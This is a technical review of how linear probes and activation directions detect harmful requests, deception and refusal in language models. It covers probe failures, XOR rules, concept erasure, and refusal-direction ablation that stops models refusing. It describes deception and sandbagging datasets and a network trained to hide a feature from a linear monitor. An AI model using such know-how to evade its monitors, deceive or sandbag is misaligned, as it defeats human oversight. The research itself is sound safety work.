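Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for malicious requests rely mainly on such differences. They tested seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Most of their probes were support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible gap, applied to the last token's activation at the final layer. They trained each probe to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless prompts, and accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts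 from the same two sets.

They then tested probes on datasets not used in training. All the probes in the table below were trained with Alpaca as the harmless data, and the numbers are percentages of examples classified correctly.

| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
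| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The HarmBench and AdvBench columns contain only harmful prompts, so they show the share that each probe caught. The best result in the experiment was 43.4%, and the Gemma 3 27B probe missed every HarmBench prompt. Larger models didn't reliably help. The Llama 70B probes caught fewer unseen harmful prompts than the 8B probes in all four comparisons. Probes on the first or middle layer still caught only 23% to 46% of AdvBench prompts.

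These results are hard to reconcile with Llorente-Saguer's AUROC of about 0.96 on HarmBench. The difference in measures may explain part of the gap. Wang and colleagues kept the threshold from training, whereas AUROC depends only on how the scores rank examples, so it can stay high when a whole dataset's scores shift.

The training data could explain the rest, though this is a guess. ForbiddenQuestions contains questions and Alpaca contains instructions, so a probe could do very well on that pair by treating questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. It would then label the harmful prompts in AdvBench harmless because they are instructions, which would explain how a probe can catch almost none of them. Llorente-Saguer's training sets had instructions in both the harmful and harmless classes, which removes this shortcut.

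### Four tests for surface patterns

Wang and colleagues first tested for surface patterns with Naive Bayes classifiers, which used only counts of words and short phrases. On data similar to their training data, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets therefore requires little more than counting words and phrases, though this doesn't prove that the probes did so.

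In a second, more direct test, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to replace the harmful terms in harmful prompts but keep the structure. "How to make a bomb", for instance, became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts as malicious. GPT-4o's instructions called for replacements that looked or sounded like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of the cleaned prompts must have been strange, though odd wording alone doesn't make a request malicious.

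In the third test, GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts while keeping their harmless meaning. The Llama 3.1 8B probe on AdvBench then correctly labelled 96.0% of them as harmless, up from 20.6% before rephrasing. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of malicious instructions. But a probe that treats any unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would also do well on the rephrased prompts, and in the earlier experiment the probes labelled most *harmful* prompts from unfamiliar datasets as harmless. Rephrasing harmful prompts in the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

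Finally, they tried the harmless prompts in XSTest. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them, so alarming words also affected the scores.

### Would a curved boundary have helped?

Wang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Gemma 3 4B using logistic regression and a neural network with 100 hidden units. All the classifiers labelled 99.0% of the familiar data correctly, but only about 23% to 30% of the cleaned prompts. On the rephrased prompts, the neural network labelled 90.2% correctly, compared with 82.7% for the support vector machine.

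A two-dimensional example shows why a more flexible boundary may not help. Suppose the first coordinate, x, measures harm and the second, y, measures phrasing typical of harmful datasets, with every harmless training prompt at (0, 0) and every harmful one at (1, 2). The difference of means is (1, 2), and a threshold halfway between the two points gives the score x + 2y − 2.5.

| Prompt | Activation | Score | Probe's label |
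|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless training prompt | (0, 0) | −2.5 | safe |
| Harmful training prompt | (1, 2) | +2.5 | unsafe |
| Cleaned prompt with the old phrasing | (0, 2) | +1.5 | unsafe (wrong) |
| Harmful prompt with new phrasing | (1, 0) | −1.5 | safe (wrong) |

This probe makes both of the errors that Wang and colleagues found, flagging cleaned prompts and missing harmful ones from a new source. A curved boundary fitted to the same two points could make the same errors, because harm and phrasing vary together in the training data. If the training data included all four kinds of prompt, the flat boundary x = 0.5 would classify every one correctly.

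Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the probes learned superficial patterns mostly because of their training data, not because their decision boundary was flat. This is narrower than their own conclusion that superficial learning is inherent in probing. They tested only one small neural network probe on one model, so more flexible probes, such as Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial classifiers, might still help once the training data contain the right contrasts.

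When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets. This suggests that the probes failed to use a distinction the models could draw, although the last token's activation may not contain the answer when the model hasn't been asked the question.

### Prompts built to defeat word matching

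If the training data are the problem, probes should do better when the two classes share vocabulary, as in XSTest. Tsatsos's probes did, beating the best text-only classifier there by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC.

The probes lost much of their advantage over the text classifier on prompts from another source. Tsatsos applied the XSTest probes to OR-Bench, which includes 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but aren't and 655 toxic ones. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840. The text classifier reached 0.640, so the margin ranged from 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.20 for the largest model.

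The probes' default threshold, where the estimated probability of "unsafe" is one half, gave these results across the four base models:

| Type of prompt | Share flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Toxic OR-Bench prompts | 59% to 81% |
| Harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful | 29% to 42% |
| Ordinary Alpaca instructions | 0% to 3% |

The probes rarely flagged everyday requests, but they often flagged harmless prompts that sound harmful. Some of these apparent errors may be labeling mistakes, because the labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process. False alarms increased when Tsatsos reused the probes on the distilled models, where the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042 in the same transfer, so a probe can still rank prompts about as well as before but need a new threshold.

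Jiao and Anderson provide stronger evidence that a linear direction can reflect more than words. They compared pairs of agent records with identical messages and final actions. The records in each pair differed only in the schema of the tool the agent called, which formally describes what the tool does and what inputs it takes. The unsafe version lacked some of that information. At each layer, they calculated the difference between the mean activations of unsafe and safe records, then measured how often the unsafe record scored higher in held-out pairs.

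At the best layers, the direction ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly in guard models and up to 98% in general-purpose ones. The guard models' own verdicts did no better than chance on the same pairs. When Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to the schema of a tool the agent never called, the direction's accuracy dropped to near chance. The direction was therefore responding to missing information about the tool in use, not simply to missing text.

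Another set of pairs differed in whether the record contained openly harmful content. The direction for harmful content was nearly perpendicular to the one for unsafe tool use, and each direction ranked its own kind of pair more accurately than the other kind. A probe trained only on harmful requests could therefore easily miss an unsafe tool call, such as a dangerous payment.

So far, these results concern prompts and records that nobody wrote to fool a particular probe, and people can also evade probes deliberately.

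### Probes for deception

Deception raises a similar problem, because deceptive answers to different tasks may have little in common. Researchers often train a deception probe by giving a model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe learns to predict which instruction preceded the statement.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes like this on Gemma 2 9B. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so the probes couldn't simply detect whether the completed statement was true. They then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive answers. With the standard pair of instructions, AUROC averaged 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on a small validation set, raised the average to 0.721.

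They also wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. This average is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test results to choose the probes. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of trials, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the 16. Choosing a probe for a known kind of deception seems to help, but not always.

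No hyperplane tested worked well on all ten datasets, but linear probes trained on each dataset's own answers reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

The standard probe did worst on a part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Its AUROC there was 0.374, which is below chance, so honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It answered truthfully about the 737 MAX, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may have reacted to the model breaking from its assigned role. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies correctly classified the answer as honest.

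Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked at whether such failures happen because the needed information is missing. They trained a probe on deceptive role-playing by Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.706 and 0.874 on two datasets that involved concealing insider trading, and 0.606 on one that involved sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

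They then reduced the activations to the 100 directions along which the role-playing data varied most, known as principal components. Linear probes trained on the other datasets within this smaller space reached 0.87 to 0.95. Each dataset therefore had a suitable flat boundary, but training on role-playing had produced a different one.

Training on role-playing could even produce a good boundary if the probe used the right components. Yoo and Skapars fitted the probe's weights to role-playing alone but used labelled examples from the target dataset to choose its components, adding whichever one most improved the result at each step. With an average of 14 components, AUROC on sandbagging reached 0.832. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily gave no such improvement, which suggests that the original probe relied on features specific to role-playing.

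Nobody can choose components this way for a kind of deception they have no examples of. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe what each component seemed to represent and rate how well it would generalize, without using the target data. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider trading dataset, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

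## Which safety rules can no single hyperplane express?

In many of the failures described so far, a suitable flat boundary existed, but the training data led the probe to learn a different one. Some rules, though fewer than people often suppose, have no suitable flat boundary in a given set of coordinates, so better data can't help a linear probe learn them.

### Rules that combine two features

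Suppose an activation has two coordinates. A is 1 when a text asks for working instructions, B is 1 when the subject is explosives, and each is 0 otherwise. A weighted sum with a threshold can express the rule "unsafe only if both are true" exactly, as A + B > 1.5, because only the point (1, 1) reaches 2. Similarly, "unsafe if either is true" is A + B > 0.5, and "B without A" is B − A > 0.5. The rule "at least three of these ten warning signs" is also a threshold, requiring the sum of ten such coordinates to be greater than 2.5.

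Two yes-or-no features give four points, and there are 16 ways to label four points safe or unsafe. Cover's formula, with d = 3, gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings that a hyperplane can separate. The other two are exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one feature is true, and its negation.

The share of rules that a hyperplane can express falls quickly as features are added, from 104 out of 256 for three features to 1,882 out of 65,536 for four. Most of the inexpressible rules are arbitrary patterns that nobody would want to enforce, so these counts are poor evidence of how often real safety rules are linear.

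### The owner and the stranger

Suppose an agent looks after a key, which it should give to the owner and withhold from a stranger. Let x be 1 if the person asking is the owner, and let y be 1 if the agent hands over the key. A linear probe needs weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b that make the score w₁x + w₂y + b positive for the unsafe cases and no others.

| Person asking | Key | (x, y) | Verdict | What the probe needs |
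|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | withheld | (0, 0) | safe | b ≤ 0 |
| Owner | handed over | (1, 1) | safe | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |
| Owner | withheld | (1, 0) | unsafe | w₁ + b > 0 |
| Stranger | handed over | (0, 1) | unsafe | w₂ + b > 0 |

Adding the two safe conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. Adding the two unsafe conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so no linear probe can classify all four cases correctly. The earlier example of the word "stop" in requests about a seizure or a rescue has the same form.

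A hyperplane can classify at most three of these four cases correctly. For example, the test y − x > 0.5 catches the stranger who receives the key but misses the owner who is locked out. That test is enough if refusing the owner is merely unhelpful, because the stranger with the key is then the only unsafe case. A rule that sounds like exclusive-or often becomes linear once someone decides that only one of the two mistakes is a safety failure.

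If the rule treats both mistakes as unsafe, the probe needs a product of the coordinates. The expression x + y − 2xy equals 1 in both unsafe cases and 0 in both safe ones. The boundary it defines is curved in x and y, but would be flat if the activation had xy as a third coordinate.

### Safe ranges and unsafe islands

Even with one feature, a hyperplane cannot separate safe values from unsafe ones if the safe values lie in the middle. Suppose a coordinate measures the dose in medical advice, and only doses from 2 to 4 are safe. A linear probe that flags positive scores should flag 1 and 5 but not 3. Since 3 is halfway between 1 and 5, its score is the average of their scores. If the probe flags both 1 and 5, that average is positive, so it also flags the safe dose of 3.

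Two half-spaces together can express this rule, one for doses of at least 2 and the other for doses of at most 4. The single curved test (x − 3)² ≤ 1 is equivalent. The set of points that pass all of several flat tests is called a polytope, and SaP uses one as its safe region.

Polytopes are also limited because they are always convex, meaning they contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. Suppose there are safe texts at (−2, 0), (2, 0), (0, −2) and (0, 2), and an unsafe one at (0, 0). The unsafe text might be a question about mixing two cleaning products, and the safe texts harmless questions about each product separately. Any convex region that includes (−2, 0) and (2, 0) also includes (0, 0), so no number of additional flat tests can exclude the unsafe text without also excluding a safe one.

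Flat tests can still describe this island if they are combined differently. A detector could use four flat tests to flag a text only when x and y are both between −1 and 1, which makes the safe region everything outside a square. The obstacle is therefore the requirement that safe texts pass every test, not the flatness of the tests.

In real activations with 4,096 dimensions, an unsafe text is almost never an exact island among four safe ones, because small differences in other coordinates let a hyperplane separate them. If those differences are accidental, the hyperplane will fit the training texts and fail on new ones. A probe can therefore fail on new texts because of the rule's shape, even if its training accuracy was perfect.

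### Linearity belongs to a layer

These impossibility results all depend on the choice of coordinates. A language model computes new coordinates at every layer, and one of them may already be the combination that a linear probe can't compute.

In the key example, adding one neuron makes the rule linear at a later layer. Suppose that layer keeps x and y and also computes z = ReLU(x + y − 1), which is 1 when the owner receives the key and 0 in the other three cases. The linear test x + y − 2z > 0.5 then classifies all four cases correctly. Because the same rule is nonlinear at the earlier layer, a claim that a concept is linear is incomplete unless it specifies the layer.

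Models seem to compute more of these combinations than one might expect. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that a language model with directions for two features will often also have a direction for their exclusive-or, even if it has no obvious use for it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, an essay from January 2024, describes experiments that were meant to refute this but ended up supporting it. Shah did not expect it to hold everywhere, since the extra direction takes up room that a model might need for something else. A comment on the essay suggests that models compute features messily, so the representation of one feature depends slightly on which others are present. This would let models fit more computation into the same number of layers.

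Extra directions of this kind make more rules linear, but they can also cause probes to fail in a new way. Suppose a model has one direction for "harmful" and another for the exclusive-or of "harmful" and "in French". If all the training texts are in English, the two directions always agree, and a probe might give each a weight of one half. It then scores harmful English texts 1 and harmless ones 0. In French, a harmful text scores 0.5 from the first direction and a harmless one scores 0.5 from the second, so the probe can't tell them apart. As in the earlier example of harm and phrasing, the solution is to add the missing texts to the training data rather than to curve the boundary.

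### A feature that logistic regression can't read

A 2026 puzzle from the AI safety education group BlueDot contains a clear case of a feature stored nonlinearly. In it, a small network labels short texts with eight yes-or-no features, such as whether they mention food, a colour or a country. Logistic regression on the network's second-layer activations detects seven of the features with an AUROC of at least 0.995, but it gets 0.487 on whether a text mentions a country, which is no better than guessing. A small neural network trained on the same activations gets 0.987 on that feature.

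The country feature turned out to share a direction with the food feature. In simplified numbers, the scores along that direction look like this:

| Text mentions | Score along the food direction |
|---|---|
| neither food nor a country | −3 |
| a country only | −1 |
| food and a country | +1 |
| food only | +3 |

The score's sign predicts the food label, and its distance from zero predicts whether a text mentions a country. Country texts have scores in a middle range, so no single threshold can pick them out. Squaring the score fixes this, and the squared score alone predicts "mentions a country" with an AUROC of 0.976.

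In the same network, whether a linear probe can read the country feature depends on the layer. The network labels every feature with more than 95% accuracy, and its final step is a linear score passed through a sigmoid, so the country feature must be close to linear by the last hidden layer. A linear probe couldn't read it a few layers earlier, so someone who probed only the second layer with logistic regression would have concluded that the network didn't represent countries at all.

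People can also train a network to hide information this way. One person who solved the puzzle trained a new network to prevent a linear classifier from detecting countries in its activations. The linear classifier's AUROC fell to 0.519, while a small neural network still scored 0.974. These are tiny networks built for an exercise, so they don't show how often large language models store information this way. But the result suggests that developers should avoid training a model against the linear probe that monitors it, because the model could learn to keep the information in a form the probe can't detect.

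### Days of the week in a circle

The best-known evidence from large models comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), in which Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need more than one dimension. They called a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into either two statistically independent parts or two parts that never occur together. A feature made up of latitude and longitude could fail this test because the two might be independent. The days of the week, which form a circle in calendar order in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, came close to passing it.

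Engels and colleagues then checked whether models use the circle. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

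When a model's activations represent the days of the week as points around a circle, a straight line in the circle's plane can separate any single day, or any run of neighbouring days such as the weekend, from the rest. It can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because the segment from Monday to Wednesday crosses the segment from Tuesday to Thursday. A line can express 44 of the 128 possible rules about which days are allowed. An access rule that depends on the day might therefore need a nonlinear boundary, unless other coordinates of the activation, or a later layer, already mark the permitted days.

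Engels and colleagues call the circle nonlinear only because the subspace it lies in has more than one dimension. They agree that it is linear in the sense that it lies in a small flat subspace. This matters for safety because a feature can occupy several dimensions (as refusal would if it filled a cone of directions) and still lie entirely on one side of a hyperplane.

A smooth shape in a model's activations can also be misleading. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" moves the activation a little towards Monday, as if position on the circle of weekdays tracked time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the points between two days represent anything in a model. In Llama 3.1 8B, it found that clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Weather phrases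 such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size.

Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation halfway towards the next day and asked the model to predict an hour. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. When they moved activations steadily around the circle at an early layer, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Finally, they took nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. After they subtracted the effect of the preceding words, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

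So the circle looks more like seven points that happen to lie on a ring. Weekdays are an easy case for this result because there are only seven of them, and a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might behave differently. Gupta and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle in its calculations. None of this work shows that models store harmfulness in a curved form, and a researcher who finds a curved pattern in harmful prompts would need similar tests before building a curved safety boundary around it.

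### What linear erasure removes

Another way to study the limits of hyperplanes is to remove what they can detect about a concept and examine what remains. Concept erasure edits activations so that a classifier can no longer detect a chosen concept in them. In *LEACE* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues worked out exactly when this succeeds against linear classifiers.

Let Z be the label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and let p be the share of unsafe texts. For each coordinate of the activation, the covariance with the label is

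Cov(hᵢ, Z) = p(1 − p) × (unsafe mean of hᵢ − safe mean of hᵢ)

The covariance is zero exactly when the two class means are equal. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if this holds for every coordinate. The "if" direction holds because the training loss, as in logistic regression, is a convex function of the score, so the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the class's average score. If both classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, and a constant guess of that score does at least as well as the predictor.

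The eraser they derived from this makes the class means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. With two classes, it measures each activation along the covariance-corrected direction from the earlier example, then shifts that activation along the difference of means. For the six points in that example, it measures along (43, −41), shifts along (3, −1), and moves both class means to (3.5, 2.5).

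The owner-and-stranger rule shows how much information about a label can survive erasure. Its safe points, (0, 0) and (1, 1), average to (0.5, 0.5), and so do its unsafe points. The covariance with the label is therefore already zero, and the eraser removes nothing, even though x and y together determine the label. The theorem guarantees that logistic regression will learn nothing from such data, but it doesn't cover accuracy, which isn't a convex loss, so a hyperplane can still beat chance by classifying three of the four points correctly.

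A later layer could also compute the exclusive-or and turn the "erased" concept back into a direction. For deep networks, Belrose and colleagues apply their eraser at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that the guarantee holds for the data used to fit the eraser but not automatically for new data. It also warns that neural networks may still recover the concept, so tests of erasure should include them.

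### Does perfect erasure destroy everything else?

To erase a concept completely, rather than only linearly, a method would have to make the activation statistically independent of the label, so that no classifier, linear or nonlinear, could predict the label from the activation. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* that this is infeasible in the general nonlinear setting without losing what makes the model useful. If they are right, this is a serious problem for any method that tries to remove harmful concepts from activations.

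The project page for the paper, under its original title, *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, gives the full theorem. The distortion of an edit is the average squared distance between the original and edited activations. Replacing every activation with the overall average erases the label, but also destroys all other information. According to the theorem, every other edit that makes the activations independent of the label has *more* distortion than this replacement.

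A two-coordinate example refutes it. The first coordinate is the label, 0 or 1, and the second is 1 if the text is about chemistry and 0 otherwise. All four combinations are equally common, so the topic is independent of the label. An edit then replaces the first coordinate with 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged.

| Edit | Result | Independent of the label? | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace everything with the average | (0.5, 0.5) | yes | 0.5 |
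| Replace only the first coordinate | (0.5, topic) | yes | 0.25 |

The theorem requires the distortion in the second row to be above 0.5, but it is 0.25. The edit keeps all the activation's information about the topic.

The owner-and-stranger rule gives the same result with an exclusive-or label, so the result does not depend on the label being a coordinate, as it is in this example. If the rule's four cases are equally common, replacing y with 0.5 and keeping x makes the activation independent of the label, because half of the owner's cases are safe and so are half of the stranger's. The edited activation still records who was asking, and its distortion is again 0.25 against 0.5.

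Both edits work because independence requires only that the edited activation have the same *distribution* for safe and unsafe texts. It can vary by any amount within each group.

If an activation contains only the label, erasing the label leaves nothing. More generally, perfect erasure must remove everything that helps predict the label, so the model will lose some useful knowledge wherever that knowledge also helps predict harm. How much it loses depends on the model and the concept, and no general theorem can determine this in advance.

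The abstract of the paper's July 2026 revision still contains the phrase "infeasible in the general non-linear setting". This is correct only if "infeasible" means "not always possible" rather than "never possible". The lay summary of *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* for the machine learning conference ICML more cautiously describes harmful and benign concepts as entangled, which makes erasure "difficult". That wording is consistent with the counterexamples and strong enough for the paper's practical proposal.

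### Training a model to name the harm

Yang and colleagues propose changing the model so that a linear method works better. Their method, COCA, rewrites the answers in the safety training data so that each one first identifies the potentially unsafe concept in the request, then decides how to respond, and then responds. They train the model on these answers and combine this training with existing methods for intervening on activations.

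Llama 3.1 8B trained this way had an average ASR of 10.5% on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. ASR was 2.5% for requests written in a cipher and 17.1% for PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. For Qwen 2.5 7B, ASR was 40.0% after training on the ordinary answers and 16.8% after training on the rewritten ones. Qwen's refusal rate on 250 safe XSTest prompts also fell, from 32.8% to 21.2%, so the lower ASR didn't come from refusing more requests of every kind.

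Naming the specific concept seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues instead used a stock phrase such as "violation of ethical guidelines" for every unsafe prompt, the attack success rate rose on all the jailbreaks they tested.

Their explanation is that COCA simplifies the boundary between harmful and benign activations. This is plausible because once a model has written down what is dangerous about a request, it can use that judgement directly when processing later tokens and no longer has to combine scattered clues in a single step. But the evidence for a simpler boundary is a two-dimensional plot of activations from layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, which can hide or exaggerate a gap that exists in 4,096 dimensions. A model that has learned to think about harm before answering might also resist jailbreaks without any change in the shape of the boundary. Comparing a linear probe with a small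 neural network before and after the training would test the explanation. If it is right, the neural network's advantage should shrink.

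## Is harm or refusal one direction, many directions, or something else?

Several papers report that one direction isn't enough to describe refusal or harmfulness. A concept can take up many dimensions of activation space and still be linear, so this finding doesn't imply that the structure is nonlinear, though some of these papers conclude that it must be.

### Four shapes that are easy to confuse

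Suppose researchers collect all the vectors that make a model refuse when added to its activations. Those vectors could form any of four shapes.

| Shape | Example in two dimensions | Does a mixture of two members also belong? |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | positive multiples of (1, 0) | yes |
| Several separate directions | positive multiples of (1, 0) and of (0, 1) | not necessarily |
| Cone | every (a, b) with a and b at least 0, except (0, 0) | yes |
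| Curved set | the circle of points (cos θ, sin θ) | no, the midpoint of two points lies inside the circle |

The first three shapes are made of rays from the origin, and one linear score, a + b, is positive for every vector in them. Only the curved set has no linear structure. On the circle, no direction has the same meaning at every point, since moving anticlockwise means going up at (1, 0) and left at (0, 1).

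### A single refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is the starting point for this debate. The researchers studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, then kept the vector that best controlled refusal on separate examples. Removing that direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

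The experiment shows that one direction can be enough to control refusal, but it leaves open whether other directions can too. The researchers picked the best candidate and had no reason to look for others that worked independently of it.

### A cone of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did look for others. They used an optimization procedure to find vectors with two properties. Adding more of the vector has to make refusal more likely, and removing it has to stop the model from refusing harmful requests while leaving its answers to harmless ones alone. They then searched for sets of perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N for which every mixture

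λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero,

has both properties. To check a cone, they drew 256 random mixtures from it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest mixtures became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened sooner in smaller models.

These cones show that there are more dimensions, but not that there is curvature. If b₁, …, b_N are perpendicular unit vectors, then a mixture λ₁b₁ + … + λ_Nb_N with nonnegative weights has a dot product of λ₁ + … + λ_N with the single direction b₁ + … + b_N. This score is positive everywhere in the cone except at the origin.

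A cone of refusal directions may not show that a model has more than one refusal feature. Suppose a harmful prompt has the activation (2, 4), a harmless one has (0, 4), and the model refuses whenever the first coordinate is above 1, regardless of the second. Removing the direction (1, 0) moves the harmful prompt to (0, 4), and removing (1, 1) moves it to (−1, 1), so the model stops refusing in both cases. Adding enough of either vector to the harmless prompt makes the model refuse. The direction (1, 1) passes these tests only because both prompts have a large value on the second coordinate. In a space with more dimensions, the same arithmetic allows a five-dimensional cone around a single refusal feature, provided the length of the harmful activation is at least four times its score on that feature.

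This is harder in real models because removing a direction can also affect harmless prompts. Here, removing (1, 1) moves the harmless prompt from (0, 4) to (−2, 2), a change large enough that it would probably disturb the answer. Wollschläger and colleagues penalized such side effects. Still, the number of dimensions in a cone is only weak evidence of how many mechanisms there are.

### Why perpendicular directions can interact

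Removing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the score along the other unchanged at that layer, but it can change that score at later layers. For example, if the activation is (3, 1) and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, the second becomes 4. If the first coordinate is removed beforehand, the second stays at 1. A model's nonlinear steps create further ways for perpendicular directions to affect each other.

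Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, but removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are independent in this sense if removing either one doesn't change the cosine between the activation and the other at any of the layers studied.

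They then searched for refusal directions close to this standard and found several. Each new direction had less effect than the one before, but still clearly more than a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several at once affected refusal more than removing one. This is better evidence for several mechanisms than the cones are. However, the researchers optimized every direction towards the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding more distinct ones. Again, these results don't require a curved set.

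*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) also found that directions can interact even when they overlap little. Adding a "compliant persona" direction suppressed refusal, but its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, compared with −1 for exact opposites. Moving 10 units along the persona direction would lower the refusal score by 1.8 or 2.8, so direct cancellation could explain part of the effect. The rest would have to come from later layers.

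### Fifty-five kinds of harm

Refusal is something a model does, while harmfulness is a property of the text. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They trained each probe on only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 8B.

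The 55 directions were almost the same. Shah and colleagues measured their effective rank, here the smallest number of dimensions that accounts for 95% of the vectors' total squared length. It was one at every layer except the second-to-last.

This result may reflect the choice of comparison data more than the structure of harm. All the probes used Alpaca as their harmless data, so each direction includes whatever separates Alpaca from the harmful dataset as a whole. Suppose the harmless average is (0, 0) and three kinds of harm average (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1). The first coordinate accounts for 300 of the 302 units of squared length, so the effective rank is one, even though the second coordinate distinguishes all three kinds.

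Shah and colleagues ranked words from a collection of web text by probe score, and the weapons probe at one layer shared nine of its top ten words with the data theft probe at another. The shared words included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman", which suggest news writing more than weapons or theft. Probe accuracy also fell from an average of 90% on held-out data to 65% when the team combined the probes and tested them on other datasets.

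Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Accuracy stayed high, which they took as a sign that each kind of harm might have a "nonlinear representation space". But a second successful linear probe shows only that the activations contain a second useful direction, as Jiang found in small networks. Evidence of nonlinearity would require linear probes to fail where a nonlinear classifier still succeeds on new texts.

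### Clusters in two-dimensional plots

*Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues, January 2025) makes the most explicit claim that refusal is nonlinear. It compares activations for harmful and harmless instructions in six models with at most about 3 billion parameters. Its main evidence is a set of plots that reduce each activation, a list of 896 to 3,072 numbers, to a point on a page.

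The researchers made the plots with three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) is linear and keeps the directions along which the data vary most. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear and are designed to keep neighbouring points together. The researchers scored the separation between harmful and harmless points on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and −1 means very strong separation. For Qwen2 1.5B, the best score was −0.44 with PCA and −0.89 with UMAP. The nonlinear methods separated the points better than PCA in all six models, and the researchers concluded that refusal itself is nonlinear.

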